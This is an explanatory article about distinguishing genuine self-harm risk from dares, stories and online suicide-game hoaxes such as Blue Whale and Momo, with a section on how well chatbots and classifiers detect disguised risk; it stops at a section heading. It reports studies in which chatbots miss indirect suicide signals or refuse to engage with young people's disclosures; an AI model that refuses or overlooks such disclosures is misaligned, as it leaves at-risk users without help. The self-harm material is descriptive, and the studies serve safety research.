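# Detecting self-harm risk presented as a game, a dare or a story

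## Challenges, hoaxes and stories: what has to be told apart

Young people often talk about danger through dares, jokes about dying, role-play with chatbots and horror stories. Most of this is harmless, but some of it comes from young people in real danger, and teachers, content moderators, helpline staff and chatbot companies have to work out which is which. They can draw on research into social media challenges, clinical practice with suicidal patients and tests of automated detectors, but people in these fields use terms differently.

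Three invented cases illustrate the task. A ten-year-old tells a chatbot that her class is filming jumps from a shed roof onto a trampoline, and asks how to make hers look higher. A fifteen-year-old wants help with the last chapter of a story. The hero is the same age, plays the same instrument and has also just lost a friend, and spends the chapter saying goodbye to people. A father forwards a message to his son's school about a phone game that supposedly sets children tasks for weeks and then orders them to kill themselves. Neither the father nor anyone at the school has seen the game.

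A search for alarming words would probably pick out the story and the father's message but miss the girl's message about the trampoline, even though she is the only one of the three who has announced a dangerous act.

### What counts as a challenge

An online challenge is a task that people perform, record and share online while inviting others to repeat it, though researchers have not settled on a definition. *Understanding youth participation in social media challenges* (Kobilke and Markiewitz, 2024) reviewed 66 papers published between 2014 and 2023 and found that only 15 defined the term. Those definitions shared three features: users make the content themselves, they intend others to copy it, and it spreads fast, helped by hashtags, sounds and platform algorithms. A clothing fashion or a meme that people pass on does not count as a challenge.

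The main disagreement is over whether danger belongs in the definition. Some papers in the review describe challenges as a kind of competition, others as a risky task. Kobilke and Markiewitz distinguish the two: a competitor tries to do something better than other people, while someone who takes a dare does it for approval and often at more risk. Asher, Morris and colleagues (2024) call challenges "essentially dares or competitions" in *The Forensic Mental Health Implications of Social Media Challenges*. The definition in *High-velocity trauma by social media*, a paper on injuries in adolescents, requires a reasonable likelihood of injury or even death. That definition excludes most dance challenges, so any count based on it includes only dangerous challenges.

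It seems better to leave danger out of the definition of an online challenge and add the word "dangerous" when needed. A dangerous challenge is then one whose act can plausibly cause serious injury or death, whatever the participant intends. Teenagers put a minority of challenges in that class. Evans (2021), in *Helping our community stay safe while having fun on TikTok*, reported a survey of more than 10,000 teenagers, parents and teachers in ten countries. Asked about a challenge they had seen recently, 48 percent of the teenagers called it safe, 32 percent saw some risk but still thought it safe, 14 percent called it risky and dangerous, and 3 percent called it very dangerous. These are rough proportions at best, because TikTok ran the survey and has an interest in the results, and teenagers can misjudge a stunt.

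The research literature has the opposite slant, toward negative challenges. Kobilke and Markiewitz counted 106 mentions of challenges they class as negative, compared with 16 of neutral challenges and 16 of positive ones. Anyone who learns about challenges mainly from academic papers will expect danger far too often.

### Hazard, intent and self-harm

Hazard is how likely an act is to injure or kill if someone carries it out, regardless of what anyone wants. Intent is what the person wants to happen, which may be a thrill, a good story, relief through pain, or death. Most of the confusion in this area comes from inferring one from the other.

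Kobilke and Markiewitz sort challenges by level of danger, low or high, and by "underlying intent", which can be positive (a good cause), neutral (entertainment) or negative. The ice bucket challenge, in which people doused themselves with iced water for a medical charity, has a positive intent but is classed as high-danger because of the risk of cold shock. For policymakers, they offer a finer version that splits danger into risk, meaning how probable an injury is, and harm, meaning how bad it would be. Several of the papers they reviewed use those two words interchangeably. The split is useful for cases like the ice bucket challenge, where serious harm was possible but rare.

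The grid sorts challenges well, but it is a poor way to judge people, because a reviewer has to assess the participant's intent rather than the challenge's. A child can join the nastiest stunt on the list wanting only a laugh, and somebody who wants to get hurt can use a charity event to hide it. Even for the challenges themselves, Kobilke and Markiewitz acknowledge that intent and outcome cannot always be cleanly separated. The Kiki challenge, which involves dancing beside a moving car, appears as neutral in the grid but as negative in the review's longer list of 48 challenges. This inconsistency is understandable, because the review defines negative intent partly by the risk to participants, so a dangerous act tends to get a more negative intent rating.

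A challenge's name also doesn't show whether a video is dangerous. Asher and colleagues describe a study in which researchers watched 2,000 Kiki videos and judged whether the police or an ambulance service needed to know about each one. They classed 11 percent as dangerous. A moderator who removed every Kiki video would mostly be removing harmless dancing, but one who assumed they were all harmless would miss the dangerous ones.

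Self-harm is deliberate injury to oneself, with or without a wish to die. NICE, which issues health guidance in England, gives a clinical definition in *Terms used in this guideline* that covers intentional self-poisoning or injury "irrespective of the apparent purpose of the act". On the natural reading, the injury itself has to be intentional, so a girl who breaks her leg on a trampoline has had an accident. Khasawneh, Chalil Madathil and colleagues (2021) blur the distinction between accidental and intentional injury in *Factors Contributing to Adolescents’ and Young Adults’ Participation in Web-Based Challenges*. They divide challenges into minimally harmful and harmful, and describe the harmful ones as "self-injurious behavior", with the cinnamon challenge as their example. Under that usage, many teenagers who were showing off would be counted as having self-harmed. Some cases are borderline,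 though. A few challenges on Kobilke and Markiewitz's list consist of hurting one's own skin on camera. Because the injury is the task, a participant arguably meets the NICE definition even if the whole point was to impress friends.

### Reports of games that nobody has seen

A suicide-game hoax is a false or unsupported report that an organised online game leads players step by step to suicide. Blue Whale and Momo are the best-known examples. Hwb's *What are dangerous online hoaxes and challenges*, an article by the child-protection specialist Zoe Hilton, describes the usual plot, in which a hidden villain gives children increasingly harmful tasks and sometimes blackmails them to keep them playing. In newer versions, the villain is a spirit that can control minds.

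The Department for Education's *Harmful online challenges and online hoaxes* (2021), advice for schools in England, defines a hoax as "a deliberate lie designed to seem truthful". That definition may fit whoever started the rumour, but it does not fit the father, who believes it, and some rumours may not have started as lies. The term "false or unsupported" covers all these cases without requiring anyone to find out who lied.

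Sources also disagree about how to classify hoaxes. Hilton separates them from challenges because the challenge in them is fake. Internet Matters' *TikTok explores effective responses to dangerous online challenges* covers the same TikTok-commissioned research but lists hoaxes as a subcategory of dangerous challenges. Kobilke and Markiewitz's grid doesn't record whether a challenge exists, so Blue Whale, marked "allegedly", appears in the high-danger corner next to a stunt in which two people sweep the legs from under a third. Blue Whale was also the most studied challenge in their sample, with 22 papers. Asher and colleagues present it as fact, while *Reconceptualising the Digital Gender Divide, Accommodating New Forms of Virtual Gender-Based Violence* reports that no evidence ever linked it or Momo to self-harm or suicide attempts. For a reviewer, whether a challenge exists is a separate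 question from how dangerous it would be if it did.

A hoax that spreads widely can cause a moral panic, which is public alarm out of proportion to the evidence for a threat. In *The Momo Challenge*, Phippen and Bond apply the term to the British alarm over Momo. SWGfL's *Read the 'Digital Ghost Stories' Report* explains that people share their concern about a threat whether or not anyone has substantiated it, and that this sharing increases the concern. The father is contributing to this, though he means well.

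### How the frame relates to the danger

The frame is the form in which someone presents an act or a request, such as a game, a dare, a joke, a role-play or a story. It can relate to real danger in at least three ways, and each needs a different response.

In a dare, the person does not want to be hurt, but the act can kill. The girl with the trampoline wants a better video, and her motives are probably typical. Mancone, Celia and colleagues (2025), in *Psychosocial profiles and motivations for adolescent engagement in hazardous games*, surveyed 1,028 pupils at five Italian schools. About a quarter had played at least one hazardous game, such as riding on the outside of a moving car, and their reasons were mainly adventure, fun and relief from boredom. Susceptibility to peers was the strongest predictor, with each standard step up on that scale roughly doubling the odds of having played.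 Self-harm tendencies did not improve the prediction once the analysis accounted for susceptibility to peers, boredom and impulsiveness.

A dare can still involve a risk of self-harm. Considered alone, self-harm tendencies were weakly associated with playing, and about 15 percent of all pupils, including non-players, fell into a group with high self-harm scores. Reviewers can't use these traits to pick out likely players, because the statistical model classified only 74 percent of pupils correctly, while labelling everyone a non-player would have been correct for 75.5 percent.

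The useful response to a dare is about the act: what a bad landing does, who could stop the game, and how to get a good video from the ground. The girl did not ask about suicide, and giving her a helpline number would not make the trampoline any safer. Telling a younger child "you could die" may not help much either. Asher and colleagues cite classic research in which children under five thought death was temporary, and children understood only by about age nine that everyone dies, including themselves.

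In a disguised disclosure, by contrast, the story stands for the writer's own plan, and the danger lies in the intent, even if the text describes no hazardous act. Disguised risk is any real danger to a person that the frame makes harder to see, whether or not anyone meant to hide it, so the term covers the trampoline too. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health with an AI system, used a language model to judge transcripts for suicide risk. The model's instructions warned that users might "use indirect language or test the waters", and that denial can coexist with genuine risk.

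Whoever responds to the story has to turn from the hero to the fifteen-year-old who wrote it, and ask whether any of it is about them and, if so, how far it has gone. A mental health professional in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) named plan, intent, means and access as the four key things to ask about. Advice on the dangers of the act suits a dare, but it would be almost useless to someone who wants the danger.

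Often the game, dare or story conceals no risk. This is true of most horror fiction and most talk about games, where players routinely mention dying. The right response is usually to carry on and, if the person is writing a story, help with the ending. But the fifteen-year-old's chapter could just as easily be harmless fiction. Many young writers give a hero their own age and hobbies, and the text alone may not show whether the writer is at risk.

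The game in the father's message isn't real, but a frightened child may have prompted him to write. Pupils in *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying* repeated such stories as fact, including one about games that threaten to kill a player's parents. In the survey Evans reported, 31 percent of teenagers who had come across these hoaxes said they had suffered some negative effect. The school should therefore respond, but not in the way the message asks. The Department for Education tells schools to check the facts with a reliable source first, and advises that naming a hoax in a direct warning is generally unhelpful. If pupils are taking part in a real challenge that could harm them, it advises schools to address the challenge directly.

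### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier is a program that assigns a label or a risk score to a message, a video or a conversation. Both classifiers and human reviewers can flag a harmless case (a false positive), such as a ghost story that leads to a call to the writer's parents, or miss a dangerous one (a false negative).

Chatbots often miss suicide risk when young people only hint at it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, using scenarios that clinicians wrote. In half the conditions, the chatbot was also given the user's age and instructions to focus on safety. This cut the overall failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 percent, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52 percent. The figure is only a rough guide to how chatbots handle fiction, because the teenagers were simulated and a hint in a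 chat differs from a short story. Fiction is probably harder, since it gives the chatbot a good reason to take the words at face value.

Some designers respond by deliberately flagging more text. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025), one agent has instructions to label any ambiguous text as suicidal, and its examples of suicidal text include a sentence that only announces a story about suffering. This is more defensible because the agent casts one vote among several, but used alone it would flag much of any school's creative writing. During a moral panic, it would also flag hundreds of forwarded warnings that contain the same words as a real disclosure, which would delay review of the disclosure.

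Flagging too much may also do harm. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"*, argue that a chatbot's refusal can be one more barrier for a young person already reluctant to seek help. They also criticise a child-safety test that may flag a teenager's sensible question about what happens if someone drinks too much at a party. A clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* expected that a user who felt hopeless would read a refusal as "even the AI doesn't want to help me."

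Even when a system correctly flags a message as a sign of risk, its reply may still be unsafe. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight language models responded to disclosures of suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Replies were riskiest mainly when the models overlooked what the person had disclosed, but also when they refused to engage. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more, but did not reliably make their replies safer. A response protocol developed by clinicians reduced both the risk in the replies and the number of refusals.

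## How to check whether a reported challenge exists

The Department for Education tells schools to check a report like the father's with a reliable source before acting on it. This is hard because police forces, schools and national newspapers have all passed on stories about suicide games without confirming them. A police warning shows that somebody in the police believed the story, but the checker still has to find out what that person had seen.

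The check has five steps:

1. Trace the report back to whoever published it first, and find out what evidence they had.
2. Look for posts, videos or messages from participants that are older than the press coverage. The date on which somebody made an item matters more than the date on which a reporter found it.
3. Ask whether the platform or the police found the content themselves or were reacting to the news.
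4. Sort the cases. Keep those in which the young person named the challenge apart from those in which a parent, reporter or official attached the name later.
5. Grade the result as unsupported, imitated after publicity, or documented.

"Unsupported" means nobody has produced content or a case that can be confirmed without relying on news reports. This is a weaker verdict than "false", but people easily confuse the two. According to Bada and Clayton (2020), in *Online Suicide Games*, the fact-checking site Snopes rated the Blue Whale story "unproven", but Polizzi (2017), in *The Blue Whale game paradox, digital literacy and fake news*, wrote that Snopes had disproven it. "Imitated after publicity" means people are taking part, or pretending to, but the earliest dated evidence of this comes after the coverage. "Documented" means investigators or researchers have identified participants, content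 or victims directly.

The grade belongs to a particular claim rather than to a name. Blue Whale needs more than one.

### Tracing the Blue Whale story

Blue Whale is supposedly a game in which an online "curator" sets a teenager 50 tasks over 50 days, the last of which is suicide. In spring 2017 the British tabloid The Sun published two stories linking it to 130 deaths in Russia. A spokesperson for The Sun told BuzzFeed News that the facts came from one of Russia's most reputable publications (*This Is How A Teenager's Suicide Sparked Panic Over "Blue Whale"*). This was Novaya Gazeta, an investigative newspaper, which had published Galina Mursalieva's article "Groups of Death" on 16 May 2016. Many other outlets repeated the figure from the same source, so the number of outlets reporting it adds nothing to the evidence.

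Mursalieva wrote an article about groups on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. According to Yablokov's summary in *Social networks of death*, she claimed that anonymous "puppet masters" ran the groups, gave teenagers tasks and set the dates of their deaths. She counted 130 child suicides between November 2015 and April 2016, and wrote that almost all the children had belonged to the same online group.

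*Blue Whale*, a BBC investigation (Adeane, 2019), examines where the figure of 130 deaths came from. Evgeny Berg, a journalist at the Russian news site Meduza, had traced it to Sergey Pestov, whose daughter died in December 2015. Pestov had used press reports and other open sources to count the deaths he thought were connected with the groups. Mursalieva rejected this account, telling the BBC that the number rested on the conclusions of more than 200 bereaved parents and that Pestov had only helped. Even by her account, the figure is a count based on what grieving parents believed about their children's deaths. She also asked how anyone could confirm such a thing, which is a fair question but doesn't justify printing the number.

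Even if the count was right and nearly all of the 130 had been in these groups, that wouldn't show that the groups caused their deaths, because teenagers who are already suicidal may seek out places where others talk about suicide. The count also started with deaths and worked back to the children's accounts. To learn anything about causes, one would need to know how many living teenagers were in the same groups, and how many deaths to expect among them anyway. Adeane notes that Russia has one of the highest rates of adolescent suicide in the world, so anyone searching six months of news for such deaths would find many.

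Snopes attributes the Blue Whale claim to a misinterpretation of Mursalieva's article. That seems too generous to the article, which did present the deaths as the work of hidden organisers. Yablokov finds no hard evidence in the article of who, if anyone, was behind the deaths, and notes that one of its two experts was Mursalieva's son. Days later the newspaper suspended its deputy chief editor, Sergey Sokolov, for telling staff to blackmail suspects during the investigation, according to Global Voices' *Russian Media and Internet Users Debate the Ethics of Reporting on Teenage Suicide* (2016).

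Official statistics did not support the claim either. Russia's children's rights commissioner said that child suicides had risen 57 percent in 2016 and named the games as a main reason. Evgeny Andreev of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow replied that the government had not yet released figures for that year, and that teenage suicide rates had been falling for five years.

### What was there before the article

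A checker who concludes only that the challenge was a hoax will miss what happened on VKontakte before May 2016. The best account is *«Группы смерти»* ("Death Groups"), by the Moscow folklore researchers Arkhipova, Volkova and colleagues (2017). In November 2015 a teenage girl in Russia's Far East posted a selfie and then took her own life. Her picture spread widely, and several gloomy VKontakte groups used her fame to attract members. Two administrators claimed that she had died while playing a suicide quest in one of their groups. The researchers suspect that the idea of driving someone to suicide through a game may have started with this boast.

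By 3 December 2015, people were forwarding warnings of mass suicides planned for the 8th. A list of supposed victims also circulated that month, and many of the people on it then posted that they were alive. Bada and Clayton, citing the BBC, therefore slightly overstate the point when they write that there was no record of the game before a single Russian article, because the rumour was already circulating about five months earlier.

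Nobody has produced dated evidence that the game was being played in those months. The evidence that is hardest for sceptics to explain comes from an investigation by the news site Lenta.ru, which Global Voices describes. People connected with the groups told Lenta.ru about a game called "Insiders", in which members posted pictures of their self-harm while a timer counted down to a date. The administrators said they used it to find teenagers at risk and talk them out of suicide. But they gave these interviews after the article had appeared, when they had reasons both to boast and to excuse themselves.

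Immediately after the article came out, a member of Arkhipova's research team joined about 50 of the groups and observed them until February 2017. The researcher posted a hashtag or a photograph where a group required it for entry, carried out no other tasks, and answered truthfully when asked if they were an anthropologist. Only three groups assigned the researcher a number and a supposed date of death. In one chat, 13 teenagers aged 14 and 15 complained about school, family and love, and sometimes about suicidal thoughts. In their last conversation, they talked about how none of them had killed themselves. In another group, members waited for a game that never began.

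The groups still posed a risk. One administrator told the researcher that nobody had to die and that members mostly supported each other, but also that the group would help a person who insisted on dying. A platform would have good reason to close that group even if no game existed.

The famous 50 tasks came later still. The earliest report of daily tasks that the researchers could find was on a Vladivostok news site on 31 January 2017. Three weeks later, a video blogger with more than two million subscribers described the 50 tasks in a warning to his young audience. Adeane's otherwise careful article mistakenly attributes the 50 tasks to Mursalieva, who had written about 50 days. Even a good debunking can date a rumour too early, so it helps to check which version of the story each source contains.

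Around that time strangers began writing to the researcher as curators. In all, 51 people made contact, either offering tasks or looking for them, and none whose age the researchers could establish was over 15. Arkhipova, Volkova and colleagues state more flatly in *Death Groups*, a set of English slides on the same work, that all the curators were schoolchildren aged 12 to 14. The longer Russian report's claim is safer, because many contacts never gave an age and others could have lied. The observation began after the article appeared, so it cannot show directly what the groups were like a month earlier, but it does show that children were acting out a story the press had helped to create.

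### What the police and the court found

Russia's main criminal investigation agency, the Investigative Committee, opened a case after checking media reports about the groups, according to its announcement *In Saint Petersburg, probe launched in inciting teenagers to commit suicides* (2016). The announcement came four days after Mursalieva's article. VKontakte said in a statement to BuzzFeed News that it regularly blocked groups that described or justified suicide, but it did not mention finding an organised game.

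In November 2016 police arrested Philipp Budeikin, a 21-year-old who had run a group called f57. The Investigative Committee said it had identified 15 group members who had died and five more who had survived attempts. The following month the committee said the victims had deleted their messages with the administrators before they died, and it asked the public to come forward with information. That may be true, but if missing messages count as a sign of coercion, no search of a dead teenager's account could produce evidence against it.

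Adeane reports that all but one of the 15 charges collapsed within a month of Budeikin's arrest. The Moscow Times' *Founder of Online 'Blue Whale' Suicide Group Sentenced* reports that he pleaded guilty in May 2017 to inciting 15 teenagers, but that investigators connected him with only two. In July a court sentenced him to three years and four months. Both girls in the case survived. Caucasian Knot's *"Death group" admin to be jailed for inciting 15-year-old Astrakhan girl* (2017) reports that officers persuaded one to give up her plans and that doctors saved the other after an attempt on 3 June 2016.

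The conviction establishes that an adult used VKontakte to urge two girls towards suicide, but not the 130 deaths, a network of organisers or the 50 tasks. Only one of the girls attempted suicide, 18 days after the article had made the groups famous. Budeikin's own statements are weak evidence because his account of his motives varied between reports. He claimed to be cleansing society, helping suicidal teenagers or just collecting likes, and friends told Berg that he posted shocking material to gain followers for his music. Some institutions nevertheless treat the verdict as proof of the whole story. Palo Alto University's *Decoding Social Media Challenges in FMH*, for example, presents him as the alleged founder of a challenge that encouraged suicide.

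### Cases that others named

Many deaths became part of the Blue Whale story because someone other than the person who died made the connection. Adeane describes a 16-year-old in Georgia, USA, who had made large paintings at school shortly before her death. Her family decided that the paintings showed blue whales, and that this explained what had happened, only after they heard about the challenge. They may have been right about the whales, but whales were a popular image among melancholy teenagers, so the paintings don't by themselves show that she was in contact with a curator.

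In Russia, the list of signs grew so long that it was almost useless. Arkhipova and colleagues found that parents and campaigners treated blue hair, checked shirts and even the use of passwords as possible signs of membership. One psychologist was suspicious of a girl who had drawn a black candle and a red rose. Anyone who searched for these signs after a teenage death would probably find a match.

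Searching can also produce new cases. The Investigative Committee of Russia's *In Krasnoyarsk, suicide of teen urged to kill herself via social media* describes how teachers across the city talked to their pupils after news of an earlier investigation. They found cuts on a 16-year-old girl's arms, and investigators immediately opened a case of suicide solicitation. The girl needed help whether or not a game was involved. But teachers who look for cuts will find pupils who self-harm for many different reasons, and during a panic any of these pupils may be counted as evidence for the game.

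Clinicians are better placed to check whether a self-harm injury is linked to a challenge, because they can ask the patient. Lupariello, Curti and colleagues (2019) reported on young people seen at a children's hospital in Turin, in a unit that assesses suspected child abuse, in *Self-harm Risk Among Adolescents and the Phenomenon of the "Blue Whale Challenge"*. Bada and Clayton summarise the paper as five case histories with an alleged link to Blue Whale, in which the patients were self-harming but not taking part in a suicide game. A year earlier, a team with some of the same members (Racalbuto, Grattagliano and colleagues, 2018) had told a forensic science conference that the challenge was "a dangerous internet phenomenon". The 2019 paper puts more emphasis on the patients' vulnerability and the internet's role in spreading self-harm.

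The five Turin cases show that self-harm can be real even when it is wrongly attributed to the Blue Whale game. Telling those patients that the game was a myth would have been accurate, but it would not have addressed their self-harm. Five patients from one hospital cannot show that nobody has played, however, and a Dutch study of adolescent suicides includes a girl who had contacted a supposed Blue Whale organiser.

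This evidence does not support the claim that an organised game caused 130 deaths. Budeikin's incitement of two girls is documented, and the children who pretended to be curators were clearly imitating what had been publicised.

### A study of the warnings

Bada and Clayton, of the University of Cambridge, studied how such stories spread. They interviewed five people who were teachers, child-protection experts or staff of non-governmental organisations. They also searched for news reports from 2015 to 2019 using terms such as "Blue Whale Challenge" and "Momo Challenge", and looked for warnings on the websites of British police forces and other authorities.

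The study found no evidence of suicide games causing mass suicide, and concluded that the media and official warnings were "mainly just serving to spread the challenge culture" and exaggerating fears about online risk. The warnings are the most useful part of the study for checking whether a challenge exists. Cambridgeshire Police told parents about "a sinister social media suicide game", and an officer in Devon and Cornwall posted a similar alert, but both acknowledged having no reports of anyone in their area taking part. Schools in several counties sent letters home. These warnings were not independent confirmation, because the people who issued them had read the same news.

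In the interviews, one teacher said that two colleagues had overheard pupils planning to "call" Momo at the weekend, and that the school then emailed parents. The pupils' talk was evidence only of a rumour. Another interviewee was sure that there was "no suicide game, no risk", which is a stronger claim than the study's evidence supports.

Bada and Clayton also counted how often blogs, tweets and other posts referred to particular outlets' stories. For Blue Whale, The Sun had the most references, about 8,500, while the BBC's coverage of Momo had about 718,500. These counts measure how widely a challenge's name spread, but they don't separate frightening stories from sceptical ones, and by early 2019 part of the press was already calling Momo a hoax.

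The study is small, and some of its conclusions go beyond its evidence. Bada and Clayton interviewed only five people, too few to represent schools or charities in general. They do not explain how they chose the interviewees, none of whom was a child. They call their news search systematic but do not report how many articles it found. They also claim that official warnings drive young people to seek out challenges, but they did not measure what any young person did before or after a warning.

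A staff member at a non-governmental organisation recalled in an interview that the media were repeating the Blue Whale story in 2015, when the organisation's helpline was taking 35 calls a day. That date would place the press coverage well before Mursalieva's article. Rumours of mass suicides did circulate in Russia in December 2015, but all the other evidence dates wide coverage to 2016 or later, so the interviewee probably misremembered the year. The helpline's call log would show whether the date is right. A checker should ask for such a record whenever the only evidence for a challenge's early date is someone's memory.

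### Momo

Momo was supposedly a stranger who sent children threats and increasingly dangerous instructions by phone, using a picture of a doll with bulging eyes. According to an article in The Conversation, the story spread quickly in Britain after a mother posted a warning in her local Facebook group. Her son had heard rumours at school and watched videos about the Momo game. She had looked it up but had seen no evidence of it herself.

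Reports of deaths linked to Momo had appeared around the world since July 2018, but none had solid evidence that the game had caused them. Bada and Clayton record that YouTube found no videos showing or promoting Momo on its platform, and that the UK Safer Internet Centre called the claims fake news. Several police forces issued warnings anyway, and one children's organisation received more enquiries from journalists than from parents.

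After the coverage, Momo did appear on YouTube and the doll became a widely shared meme. According to The Conversation's article, a bully now had enough detail to use it against someone. The dates show that Momo became widespread through the publicity, but a teacher who searched for it a month after the panic would have found plenty of examples and could easily have concluded that the warnings had been right. The claim that Momo was a game that led children to suicide is unsupported, although people do send each other the frightening picture.

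### When someone really is giving orders

Imitators can hurt people even when the original was a hoax. Arkhipova and colleagues describe four possible pairings, in which the curator and the player are each either serious or pretending. The press described a serious curator with a serious player, but the researchers never found that pairing. Nearly all the cases they found in the groups involved a curator who was pretending and a player who might believe it. One self-declared curator, apparently a girl of about 10 to 12, threatened to kill the researcher and the researcher's parents if the researcher refused a task. The researcher did not carry out the tasks, and the only consequence was removal from some chats. When players mentioned the police, child curators immediately stopped pretending and begged them not to tell their parents or their school.

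An adult anthropologist can ignore such a threat, but a frightened nine-year-old may not, and could injure herself on the orders of another child who thinks it is a joke. A finding of "imitated after publicity" is therefore still a reason to remove the accounts and talk to both children. Some of the imitation was harmless. Groups with names like "ginger cat" copied the format of curators and tasks, but asked players to water a plant or photograph their food.

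Something close to the plot of the hoax does happen, which is a more serious difficulty for sceptics. *Reconceptualising the Digital Gender Divide*, which dismisses Blue Whale and Momo, also describes a network called 764. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice announced it had dismantled the network. At least eight teenagers, some as young as 13, were direct victims between 2020 and 2025. Members allegedly forced them to injure themselves, perform sexual acts, abuse animals and attack relatives. Prosecutors charged the leaders with offences including grooming and producing child sexual abuse material, and sought life imprisonment.

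This is a second-hand account of charges rather than convictions, from a paper that selected its cases by press coverage and used chatbots to add more. A school or platform writing its own policy should check the court documents. Still, the evidence for 764 meets the checks much better than the evidence for Blue Whale, because a named authority brought specific charges involving a specific number of victims, and the case does not depend on interpreting a drawing after a death.

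The mechanism is also different. The paper treats 764 as a case of grooming and sextortion, in which an abuser wins a child's trust, obtains sexual images and then threatens to publish them unless the child obeys. The abuser doesn't need a numbered list of tasks, because they can keep making demands for as long as they have a hold over the child.

A person who has learned that suicide games are hoaxes may dismiss a child who is describing blackmail. If a pupil says that someone online is ordering her to hurt herself, the adult should ask who it is, what they have threatened and whether they have pictures of her. The adult should ask this even if she calls it Blue Whale, because a bored twelve-year-old or a criminal network could be using that name. The father's message identifies no child, account or sender, so the school can grade it as unsupported and ask him whether his son has seen or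 received anything himself.

The table applies the grades to five names. The fire fairy and the chewing-gum promotion come from Arkhipova and colleagues' list of Russian rumours about threats to children.

| Name | What the checks turn up | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Whale | Rumours from December 2015, a newspaper article in May 2016 and a disputed count of 130 deaths. Child "curators" later copied press reports, and a court convicted one adult of inciting two girls. | Organised game: unsupported. Child curators: imitated after publicity. The adult's crimes: documented. |
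| Momo | Reports from July 2018 without a confirmed case. YouTube found no such videos at first, and a meme spread after the coverage. | Suicide game: unsupported. Meme: imitated after publicity. |
| Fire fairy | A message, circulating from May 2016, that promised children they would turn into a cartoon fairy if they did something dangerous at home. Bada and Clayton list it among the suicide games for which they found no evidence. | Unsupported |
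| "Truth or Dare" chewing gum | A real promotion in Russia in 2017, with tasks such as taking a selfie from a high place. Arkhipova and colleagues describe how customers and officials linked it to the death groups, and how officials in one region ordered the gum off the shelves. | Promotion: documented. Link to suicide groups: unsupported. |
| Kiki | People filmed themselves dancing beside moving cars, and researchers watched the videos directly. | Documented |

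## What the records show about challenges and self-harm

People do dance beside moving cars for the Kiki challenge, but that doesn't show how many of them get hurt or whether any of them meant to. Challenges do injure people, and some participants die by accident. It is much less certain whether challenges lead young people to harm themselves deliberately, because the main evidence is that overdoses rise at about the same time as public interest in a challenge. There is very little research on whether challenges lead to suicide, and what exists does not point to them as a cause.

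Much of the disagreement is about whether challenges cause harm or only coincide with it. Suppose a challenge spreads in May and hospitals see more overdoses in June. The challenge may have caused the rise, but something else may have caused both, or news about the overdoses may have made the challenge famous. The cause of a stunt injury is mostly easier to establish, because the patient can tell a doctor what they were doing when they got hurt. Overdoses are harder to attribute to a challenge because a teenager can take the same drug for a video, to get high alone, or to die.

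### Injuries from stunts

In the Superman challenge, a group throws a participant through the air in a flying pose and is supposed to catch them. *High-velocity trauma by social media* describes eight patients aged 12 to 14 who came to a Hamburg children's trauma centre within ten days in December 2024. Five had broken bones near the wrist, three of them in both arms. A sixth had broken an arm again while it still had surgical nails in it, and the other two had only bruises and grazes. According to the paper's summary, all five wrist fractures needed surgery, but the table includes one that doctors set and put in a cast.

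This study draws on one hospital's past records. It has no count of injuries from an ordinary December, and nobody knows how many children in Hamburg tried the stunt, so the injury rate is unknown. The records do show that the challenge injured these eight children. The fractures also fit the stunt, since breaking both wrists is rare in children and usually follows a milder fall.

The paper also suggests, partly because five of the eight patients were girls, that fear of exclusion is drawing girls into risks that boys used to take. But if boys and girls took part and got hurt equally often, a group of eight patients would still include at least five girls more than a third of the time by chance.

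A scoping review by Middelberg and colleagues (2025) covers research from 2000 to 2024. Scoping reviews describe the published research on a topic, usually without combining the results into one estimate. According to Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Risky Social Media Challenges* (2026), the review found that many challenges have caused injuries and deaths, that most of the research is from the last decade, and that very little of it is about prevention. The Hamburg paper cites the review as evidence that reports of risky challenges have increased. More reports need not mean more injuries, because doctors may now be more likely to ask about TikTok and journals more likely to publish a case with a new name.

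### The choking game and the blackout challenge

The choking game, in which young people make themselves or each other pass out for a brief high, is much older than social media. The British Medical Journal published a report of it in 1951. "Blackout challenge" is a newer name for the same kind of act.

Busse, Harrop and colleagues (2015), in *Prevalence and associated harm of engagement in self-asphyxial behaviours (‘choking game’)*, reviewed 36 studies of people aged 20 or younger. They left out studies that described the intention as sexual, suicidal or self-harming. Across the 17 studies that included surveys, the median share of young people who had ever taken part was 7.4 percent.

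That figure is the middle of results ranging from 3.8 percent in Oregon to 54 percent in four schools in Cali, Colombia, so it is a poor estimate for young people in general. The surveys also asked about different things. One in Maine counted pupils who had only helped somebody else do it, and one in France covered dangerous games more broadly. Busse and colleagues rated only four of the surveys as good overall.

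The case reports in the review describe 180 cases, 99 of them fatal. That proportion doesn't show how likely participants are to die, because doctors have little reason to publish a case in which a child faints and recovers. The reports probably also miss some deaths. Advocacy groups put the worldwide total above 1,000, although they may be counting deaths that nobody has investigated properly.

Only 24 of the deaths were described in detail, but most of those young people had been alone. In the surveys, between 11 and 23 percent of those who had played the game had done so alone. If the detailed cases are at all typical, playing alone is much more dangerous than playing with others. In three of the surveys, between 17 and 40 percent of young people thought the game carried no risk.

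The review shows that young people die from this act, apparently without meaning to. It doesn't show how much online sharing adds to the number of deaths. The surveys date from 2007 to 2012, before TikTok existed, and where researchers asked, pupils had mostly come across the game through friends at school. But videos were already on YouTube in 2007. One study in the review examined 65 of them, and more than half showed someone having a seizure. To measure the effect of such videos, a study would have to compare young people who had seen them with similar young people who hadn't.

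A US court case, Anderson v. TikTok, depends partly on whether a challenge video caused a child's death. A ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania died in 2021, and her mother argued that TikTok's algorithm had recommended a blackout challenge video to the girl. In August 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit allowed part of the case to continue. It held that Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, did not cover TikTok's own recommendations. The ruling did not decide whether the video caused the girl's death, because judges at that stage assume that the facts in the complaint are true. TikTok's logs of what it showed her, and when, would be better evidence of this than anything in the review.

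### Overdoses around the time of a challenge

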